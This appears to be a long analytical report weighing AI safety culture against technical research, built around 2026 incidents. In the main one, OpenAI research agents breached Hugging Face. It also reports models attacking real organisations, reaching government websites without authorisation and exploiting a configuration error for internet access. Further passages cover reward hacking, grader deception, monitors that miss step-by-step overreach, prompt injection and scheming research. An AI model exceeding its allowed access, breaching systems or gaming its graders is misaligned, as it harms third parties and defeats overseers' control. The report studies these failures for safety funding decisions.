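The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI also had precautions that it used in its products but not in this research. After the attack, it ran the automatic reviewer from Codex, its coding product, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In the same hacking test, the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These are OpenAI's own experiments, and it calls some of them preliminary. The company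 had a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have affected the scores.

The case therefore supports funding both safety culture and technical research, and the cultural and technical causes are connected. The agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. If OpenAI had stopped and repaired that training in late May, its model might not have learned some of the behaviour. Stopping the June test might have changed less, because OpenAI did close the route that agents were using then, and they found another.

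Others have classified the incident differently. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance, which would make this mainly a failure of culture. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic, a criticism that points towards research. These readings address slightly different questions, since known precautions would probably have stopped this attack but may not stop a future model that is better at evading them.

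The independent investigation cannot settle the disagreement. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made errors. Most of the evidence on culture therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the attack as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

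### Five other cases

Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breaches in the weeks after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These disclosures make OpenAI's claim of a rare combination of events less convincing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the cybersecurity tests involved, which dated back to April. Meta's breach is not coded below because coding requires a known cause.

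Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) summarises some less serious incidents that Anthropic described in October. Models had exploited software weaknesses, submitted real online forms or got around limits on their access to data and tools. Anthropic said the effects were limited and did not involve customer data or internal systems. Its more worrying conclusion was that a model can exceed its instructions even when every step looks harmless. A monitor that judges one action at a time may miss such cases.

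NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports further failures at OpenAI, which disclosed in September that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The Associated Press dates such incidents to the summer, so the public probably learned of them weeks after they happened. If OpenAI knew at the time, the delay was a failure of culture, since reporting an incident requires no new science. Better monitoring would have been the remedy if OpenAI only found the incidents later, while searching old records.

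Also in September, an internal OpenAI system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). OpenAI had published its plan for stricter isolation less than a month earlier.

The last case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI did not release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

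| Case | Known precaution not applied (culture) | No adequate method (research) | How another coder might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Yes. Staff saw warnings, and tests resumed without the monitoring used in products | Yes. Nobody can reliably prevent reward hacking | Might count only culture, because known precautions would probably have stopped this attack |
| Anthropic: breaches during misconfigured tests | Yes. Isolating a hacking test is basic practice | Partly. The models attacked real systems | Might treat the misconfiguration as an ordinary mistake |
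| Anthropic: incidents described in October | Unclear | Yes. Harmless-looking steps can exceed an instruction | Might blame overly generous access to tools |
| OpenAI: government websites | Possibly, if OpenAI delayed disclosure | Yes. The agents exceeded their instructions | Might see no failure of culture if OpenAI found out late |
| OpenAI: internet access in September | Yes. Configuration checks were an obvious need after July | Partly. The system exploited the error | Might credit OpenAI's culture for the pause that followed |
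| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | No. Tests found the problem and OpenAI held back | Yes. Training did not make the model safe enough to release | Might blame a schedule that set a date before the tests were complete |

Three of the six cases clearly involve a neglected precaution, and four clearly involve a missing method. These counts do not show that research is the better use of money, because developers tend to publish incidents in which a model misbehaved, and nearly every such case will involve some failure of alignment. The cases also leave out many successful precautions, since a precaution applied in time often prevents the incident.

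The difficulty of each remedy is more informative than the count. Developers already had the neglected precautions or could have obtained them easily, whereas researchers have worked on reward hacking for at least a decade without solving it. In the model's terms, a small effort might have raised C but barely changed T. That favours spending on culture, if an outsider could have made that effort before July.

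Afterwards, an outsider had less to add. OpenAI began extending its monitoring to research, and it now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. The company has also built a system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The rule may matter more than the system, because on 27 June the staff on call decided not to stop. A grant for the rule or the system in August would mostly have replaced OpenAI's own money.

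### Safety frameworks on paper

More developers have published safety policies than have published incidents, so the policies allow a broader comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

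Risk culture is one of six headings under governance, where the median score was 20 percent. The policies contain few commitments on other parts of governance. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

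The study also indicates what companies could improve without further research. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. They also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies described open research questions instead of safeguards. The policies are therefore weak both because companies have not adopted known practices and because some of the research has not been done, and the weaknesses in governance look easier to fix.

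These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not follow its policy, and that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. A careful company could score badly because it writes little down, and a careless one could score well by hiring someone to write a better policy. A funder who paid only for higher scores might therefore get better-written policies without any change in conduct.

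### Accounts from staff

The most detailed public testimony on culture comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases and led the drafting of its current policy on dangerous capabilities. Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

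The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published longer extracts in his newsletter, thezvi. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants developers to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. But Robinson, the best-known witness for the importance of culture, also argues for research. He wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems, and in an interview he called alignment a science problem and added, "we don't know how".

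Robinson's account deserves weight because he worked on the subject and, in Mowshowitz's description, was not especially worried about human extinction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee, who writes as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success and argued that the company would learn through it if further scaling had become too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the term "iterative deployment", said that some flaws come to light only in use, but that releasing a product with known flaws speeds up sales without speeding up learning. The Hugging Face case resembles a release with known flaws, since staff had already seen the behaviour when testing resumed.

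People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson had engaged a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. He believes that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies, which would limit what staff training could achieve. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also pointed to better monitoring and more work with outside evaluators.

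Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety team, stating that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. The dismissals could be ordinary enforcement of security rules, which a careful developer also needs, or they could discourage other staff from raising concerns. The public facts do not show which, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

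In November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Researchers had not found reliable technical ways to control them, and some staff thought that the companies should stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* adds that employees feared executives had become out of touch with the risks and would put profit before safety. The lack of control methods suggests a need for technical research, while the fears about executives suggest a need for work on safety culture.

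These sources were anonymous, and staff without such worries had less reason to speak to a reporter. Still, the complaint about executives deserves attention because staff's belief in management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries in the workplace surveys. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

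Anthropic is also the closest thing to a test of whether a better culture prevents such failures. Mowshowitz, judging from conversations with staff, thinks the company works hard on its culture and that the results show, although he thinks it, too, does not appreciate the problem enough. It had the highest score for its written policy, yet its models still breached three organisations. This suggests that a somewhat better culture is not enough, but the comparison is weak because a company that looks harder for incidents will find and disclose more of them.

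### How readily developers hold back

Unlike the hospital trials, OpenAI's decisions in 2026 provide some evidence about H, the chance of holding back. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused part of its other training for two weeks and delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and on 28 September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

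These decisions required sacrifices. OpenAI, for example, gave up a major release one day before its annual developer conference. The decisions show that H is above zero, at least for short delays, and that a safety team's test results can stop a launch. But OpenAI still had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had introduced two other models the previous week, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation.

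The pauses also followed a public attack on another company. By late September, researchers and officials were calling for stronger oversight, Anthropic's executives had asked the whole industry to slow down, and technology executives were about to meet the president at the White House. Stopping was less of a competitive disadvantage because rivals might slow down too. Nobody can tell from these pauses how OpenAI would have acted without the publicity, or if its competitors had intended to continue at full speed.

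It is also doubtful that OpenAI was waiting for an adequate method, as H requires. The September pause lasted 11 days, and in November staff were still telling Axios that they lacked reliable ways to control the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes several layers of defence, including isolation during research, close monitoring of internal use and blocking safeguards at release. OpenAI may reasonably consider these adequate for now. If so, the pause gave it time to apply precautions it already knew about, which is evidence about C. If they are not adequate, OpenAI resumed without an adequate method, and H was low at that point.

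Cancelling a release does less to reduce dangers that arise before release. Jain stressed the company's "extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never intended for users. A funder who wants to raise H would need to influence decisions about training and internal use, which outsiders can rarely observe.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for a recent model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the purpose was to strengthen security. Delaying pretraining takes more restraint than postponing a launch, but the example comes from the company itself, and much of computer security is applying known precautions. This example, too, is better evidence that a developer will take time to use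 available methods than that it will wait for one that does not exist.

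## What outside efforts to change AI developers have achieved

Developers changed a good deal in 2026, but mostly after their own accidents. People outside the companies have also tried to change them through public ratings, campaigns, support for whistleblowers and concerned staff, audits and a prize. Few have published what they spent, and none has measured a reduction in risk. The best available evidence is therefore whether a developer changed its behaviour afterwards, and whether anything else explains the change.

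### Public ratings

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. The evidence comes from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. The index's cost does not appear to be public.

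If ratings push companies to improve, grades should rise. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the first edition of the institute's ratings, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D+. But most of that rise came before the end of 2025. Since then only Meta's grade has risen, while four companies' grades have fallen and three have stayed the same. Part of the recent decline may be due to the institute adding indicators for serious incidents and military use.

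Meta's improvement is weak evidence that the index influences companies. The company published a more detailed safety framework, but so did several others, and the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching.

The index has had a clearer effect on disclosure. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). As evidence, he pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it, whereas there was little interest at first. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Participation was five out of eight companies then and five out of nine in July 2026, so it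 has stopped growing.

The three companies with failing grades (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) all ignored the latest survey. A rating mainly influences companies that want to look careful, but the four-developer example suggests that a change at a careless company matters most. A company that rejects the graders' standards also has little reason to improve its grade. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises models that customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its graders share its views.

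AI Lab Watch was a much cheaper rating. From 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman ran the website without funding, scoring developers on the actions he thought they should take. He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025, but in a discussion of his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he said, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 50 percent meant. The last post listed in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, is from June 2025. In September he announced that he no longer maintained the site, though he might return to it or hand it over.

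Stein-Perlman gave no reason in that notice, but he had already expressed doubts about what such work could achieve. In early 2025 he wrote that developers' safety policies were too weak to matter and that outsiders should assume every company does whatever its leaders want. He thought safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended more on leaders' willingness to take moderately costly steps than on better plans from the safety teams. If he is right, those companies need a higher C, the chance of adopting an available method, more than another method. Publishing a list of what they should do would not make their leaders more willing to do it.

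### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest success came in 2024, when outsiders learned that OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, to keep equity they had already earned. For many staff, that equity was worth far more than their salary. The Information reports that the policy caused trouble for OpenAI in May 2024, that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

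Publicity almost certainly caused this change. The demand was specific, meeting it would end an obvious embarrassment, and OpenAI had good reason to keep the policy until the public learned of it. The reversal was also easy for OpenAI, because it did not have to delay a product or buy anything. But former staff and journalists did most of the work, and no grant appears to have paid for it. A funder could have helped by paying for legal advice, which would have made former employees less afraid to speak.

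OpenAI still had other ways to discourage criticism. It could let former employees keep their shares but exclude them from the events at which they could sell them. Some US senators knew this and asked for further commitments, but Stein-Perlman complained in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that OpenAI's reply ignored all the important questions. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, which could deprive them of large future payouts. OpenAI's internal reporting channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against any complaint.

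The reform did not spread to the whole industry either. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

More Light, a nonprofit that protects insiders at AI developers, hopes to win such changes through legal pressure. According to a profile from Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, More Light sought about $700,000 for its first year to cover staff, basic infrastructure and an emergency fund. It said it was already protecting one person in conflict with a developer, along with witnesses who had faced intimidation and cyberattacks. Because its work is confidential, a funder would find its results hard to check.

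### From a campaign to a published policy

The best case to trace from a campaign to a changed practice is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. It happened in five steps:

1. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a small Berlin nonprofit, looked at six developers. Only OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) attributed that to the scandal over exit agreements.
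2. The group launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 former AI employees, lawyers, academics and others signed. It also lobbied companies in private. One company, which The Information does not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.
3. By November 2025 Anthropic had told the institute behind the AI Safety Index that it planned to publish more about its policy soon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records this reply to the company survey, along with details that Anthropic supplied about confidentiality and retaliation.
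4. Anthropic then published the policy. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, it states that the law protects staff from retaliation if they report internally that the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments.
5. The group started checking the text. It wanted to know the legal basis for that statement, and how far the policy covered research partners and people who work for Anthropic without being employees.

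The size of the GTR AI Safety Fund's grant to the group is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost per published policy. The campaign was probably cheap, since it was mainly a small group writing, recruiting signatories and talking to companies.

The evidence that the campaign caused the change is fairly good. Anthropic acted within months, on exactly the point the campaign had raised, and before the incidents of 2026. The group's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that Anthropic seemed to have moved without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal, which would rule out the two most obvious other explanations. However, Koch has an interest in that conclusion, and California passed a law in September 2025 that protects some AI developers' staff when they report catastrophic risks. Anthropic may have decided that it would soon need a public policy anyway. In that case,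 the campaign would have brought publication forward by some months, which is worth less than a permanent change.

The same campaign targeted other developers, but four of the six companies still had not published their whistleblowing policies after Anthropic's decision. Google DeepMind had not published its policy when the campaign began, even though, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, shareholder representatives had also asked Google to improve its whistleblowing system.

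The achievement was also modest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says it rates only whether a policy is public, not whether it works. There is no public evidence that more people at Anthropic have reported concerns since, or that a report has changed a decision. The protection is only as strong as the safety policy it refers to, because employees can report that Anthropic is breaking that policy but cannot stop the company from rewriting it.

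### Staff who organise and staff who train

Employees can influence a developer in ways that outsiders cannot, because the company needs them. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with its main idea. The similar wording suggests that executives had noticed the letter, but it is weak evidence that the letter changed their minds, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same month, which gave every chief executive a better reason to call for caution.

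After the executives made these promises, Pamela Mishkin organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which brings together employees of several companies, and Cassie Pritchard began trying to organise a trade union focused on safety. These efforts came too late to have caused the promises, but they might help to enforce them. Employees can see whether a training run stops, and a company that breaks its word risks losing people it can't easily replace. Neither group has a public budget or any results yet. Public protest by staff may also make managers defensive, in which case an internal memo could achieve more.

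The AI Leadership Collective, a nonprofit founded by Cecilia Callas and Rupi Sureshkumar, took a friendlier approach. It aimed to help employees who care about safety carry out projects at their own companies, such as setting up review boards on which several companies would examine one another's models. The founders planned a pilot for 25 people from leading developers, with a three-day retreat followed by three months of weekly study groups and advice from mentors. Catalyze Impact gives the cost as $264,000 for the six-month pilot, or $532,000 for a year with 50 people. Both work out to a little over $10,000 per participant.

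This pilot is the closest match to the culture programmes in hospitals, and it is very cheap. If one of the 25 participants got a developer to adopt a useful precaution that it would otherwise have ignored, the precaution would have cost about $264,000. However, the founders reported only interest from employees at companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft, and no results appear to be public. They planned to judge the pilot by whether participants completed their projects and whether measures of safety at their companies improved. Completing a project does not show that it mattered. An improvement at a company could have many causes, and 25 people spread over several companies with thousands of staff would be unlikely to produce a visible one.

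The participants would also have been people who already cared about safety. If Stein-Perlman is right that companies do what their leaders want, the participants may be like the junior doctor in the English study, who knew the right procedure but lacked the power to apply it.

### Auditors inside the companies

Audits have advanced further than any other outside effort, at least in how much access developers allow. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

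The main example so far is METR's 11-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to a summary shared by Stein-Perlman, the study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so it began a month before Amodei's essay. The commitment in that essay therefore publicized and extended work Anthropic had already started. Donors deserve part of the credit, since METR could not have supplied the staff without them. But the attack on Hugging Face also came before the study and may explain why Anthropic wanted outside scrutiny that summer.

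Giving auditors access lowers risk only if an audit changes a decision or the company behaves better because it expects one. METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic's risk assessment could have had such an effect, but the public record does not show Anthropic delaying or stopping anything because of it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why current audits are limited. Developers agree to them through private contracts and can substantially influence their timing, their scope and what the auditors publish. The paper sets out four levels of assurance:

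- At level 1, the best of current practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

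METR's study seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had internal data and weeks of access, but Anthropic redacted part of the result and dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power. An embedded evaluator may still miss the most important facts if the company can withhold information.

The higher levels need new methods, such as ways to analyse secret material without revealing it. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists to help fund research into these methods, as well as independent checks on the quality of audits. Improving how developers are run therefore depends partly on technical research. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations, but not about its description of the access auditors now get.

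The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize takes the idea further by having developers inspect one another. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn has guaranteed $5 million and will add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million. If other donors gave $10 million, the prize would reach its $20 million maximum. It has no deadline, and the fund may also make grants to people preparing an inspection.

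The prize had no announced winner by 1 November 2026, so it has not yet changed anything at a developer. The donor pays little if nobody succeeds. But even $20 million is unlikely to persuade a developer, since Anthropic spends that much on computing in under five hours. It could persuade a nonprofit to spend a year negotiating between developers. AI developers now have at least some of the shared fear of another accident, which was one of several pressures behind peer inspection in the nuclear industry. The fund would also pay for inspections to start, and a company could admit its rivals once, show them little and never admit them again.

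### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Campaigners and raters put much of their effort into getting developers to make written promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best test of how long such a promise lasts. *The current state of RSPs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) explains that such policies combine a plan for assessing risk with a plan for how the company will respond. They are attractive because people who disagree about when danger will arrive may still agree in advance on how to react.

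In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic was to apply a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, it relaxed one of the requirements. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noticed the change. He wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the protections no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model if they had any access to the systems that process it. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure that it was, and he objected to weakening a requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it.

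In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and, because of competition, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development, and under the new version Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and risk reports. By July, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned such pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI had since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

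Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since one company's restraint achieved almost nothing in the four-developer example. Even Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of the companies, wrote that a responsible developer should not pause alone. He thought it should instead speak openly about the danger and about what it would do in different circumstances, which none of the companies had done. A company that replaces an unrealistic promise with an honest one may not have become more reckless.

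Still, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. If competition was reason enough to drop it, the pledge was never going to bind the company in the situation it was written for. H, the chance that Anthropic would hold back, may have fallen in February or may have been low all along. Either way, a funder who had paid for the pledge would have little lasting benefit from it.

The change had little effect on Anthropic's rating. The experts called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and told Anthropic to reverse the change, but the company kept its overall grade of C+ and remained in first place. Because the grade combines 37 indicators, dropping even the most demanding commitment among them changes it only slightly. Raters could correct this by giving demanding commitments more weight or by lowering a company's overall grade whenever it abandons one.

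The pledges were also a poor guide to behaviour. OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026, even though it had weakened its pledges. A company's promises seem to matter less than the pressure it faces when it makes a decision. Information that former employees or auditors have made public lasts longer, because a company cannot withdraw it as it can a policy.

### Other explanations for the changes of 2026

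Incidents explain the largest changes better than any campaign. OpenAI paused training after its own agents attacked another company, and its new rules addressed the specific failures the attack exposed. The ratings and letters may have prepared executives to take the attack seriously, but similar warnings earlier in the year had not led to a comparable pause.

Government action is a strong alternative explanation for developers' better paperwork, and sometimes for larger changes. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. No outside campaign has stopped a release so quickly, or against a developer's wishes.

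Stock-market listings have a less certain effect, because they may encourage companies to disclose risks but discourage them from slowing down. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so the filing gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be candid than any rating could. A company about to sell shares also wants to avoid scandals, which makes audits more attractive. But it has to show investors rapid growth as well, and a long pause would make that harder.

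The table sets each change against the best alternative explanation. The judgements in the last two columns are rough.

| Change at developers | Outside effort and known cost | Best alternative explanation | Case that the effort caused it | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed its exit terms | Former staff and journalists; no known grant | None as convincing | Strong | Yes, as far as is known |
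| Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy | Publish Your Policies; amount not public | New law in California | Moderate | Probably, but the safety rules it refers to are weaker |
| Five companies answered a safety survey | AI Safety Index; cost not public | Wish for good publicity | Strong | Yes, over two editions |
| Meta published a fuller safety framework | AI Safety Index | Legal deadlines | Weak | Yes, so far |
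| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | METR, through donations | The Hugging Face attack and stock-market listings | Moderate | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI paused training | Staff letter; cost not public | The Hugging Face attack | Weak | No, each pause was short |

The case that outsiders caused a change is strongest for changes that required little sacrifice from the developer, most of which concern what a company discloses, and weakest for those that required a lot. In the model's terms, outside efforts have probably raised C a little at the more careful developers, but there is almost no evidence that they have raised H.

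This comparison may undervalue groups that were ready when an incident occurred. OpenAI could bring in METR and Redwood after the attack only because donors had supported both for years, and Anthropic could invite METR's staff for the same reason. Without such groups, a company would have had to investigate itself. Money spent before an incident can have most of its effect afterwards, when managers are briefly willing to make changes they would normally refuse. An evaluation of METR based on a quiet year would miss that benefit, though one based only on the summer of 2026 would probably overstate it.

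## What technical safety research has delivered, and at what cost

Developers use several products of technical safety research in every major model they release. No one can point to comparable results from efforts to change developers' culture. But developers did much of that technical research themselves, and some of it works less well on 2026 models than it did a year earlier. The histories of four methods show how research becomes practice, how long this takes and who pays for it.

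### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces two answers and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This lets people teach a model a goal that they can recognise but cannot write down as a rule.

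*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the method. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did the work. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Open Philanthropy had agreed that spring to give it $30 million over three years, so philanthropy supported the organisation, though not necessarily this project.

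OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its customers in January 2022, four and a half years after the first paper. ChatGPT followed in November. The method became standard across the industry, and developers used far more data than the first paper had. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, for example, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

RLHF teaches a model to produce what its graders like, which is not always true or safe. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* warned in 2025 that sufficiently capable systems could defeat the method by deceiving their graders. There is some evidence of a related problem in current models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists a July 2026 paper in its *Scheming research* on reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader will reward. The paper found that the reinforcement learning that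 developers use in production increases this behavior. That training now includes much more than human feedback, but it shares RLHF's weakness.

### Did human feedback speed up AI?

RLHF, which began as safety research, is also the main reason to believe that such research has side effects on capabilities. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF then helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew Google, Microsoft and a great deal of investment into a race that safety researchers had hoped to avoid.

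However, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's existing knowledge easier to use without giving it much new knowledge, and Ouyang and colleagues found that scores on some standard tests fell. Google had shown in 2021 that ordinary training on written instructions and answers also made models follow instructions better, so a popular chatbot would probably have appeared before long without RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led the original study, argued in 2023 that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate what models could do and caused a more abrupt jump later. He also thought that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder problems.

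RLHF probably brought commercial chatbots forward, perhaps by months, and created a real risk that nobody can measure. This is less worrying for funders than it first appears, because developers have a commercial reason to develop methods with large capability side effects themselves. A funder who avoids paying for what developers would do anyway will therefore avoid most of these side effects too.

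Other methods have had smaller effects of this kind, or the opposite effect. Reading a model's reasoning uses computing power and adds nothing that customers notice. Protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or email hijacks an AI agent, is closer to RLHF because it makes the model safer and also makes companies more willing to give it access to their email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks in one automated test, up from 96.23 percent.

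### Training against deception

Researchers have more recently tried to train deception out of models directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers wrote a short set of rules against deception, including one to assume that a doubtful action breaks the rules. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about the rules before acting.

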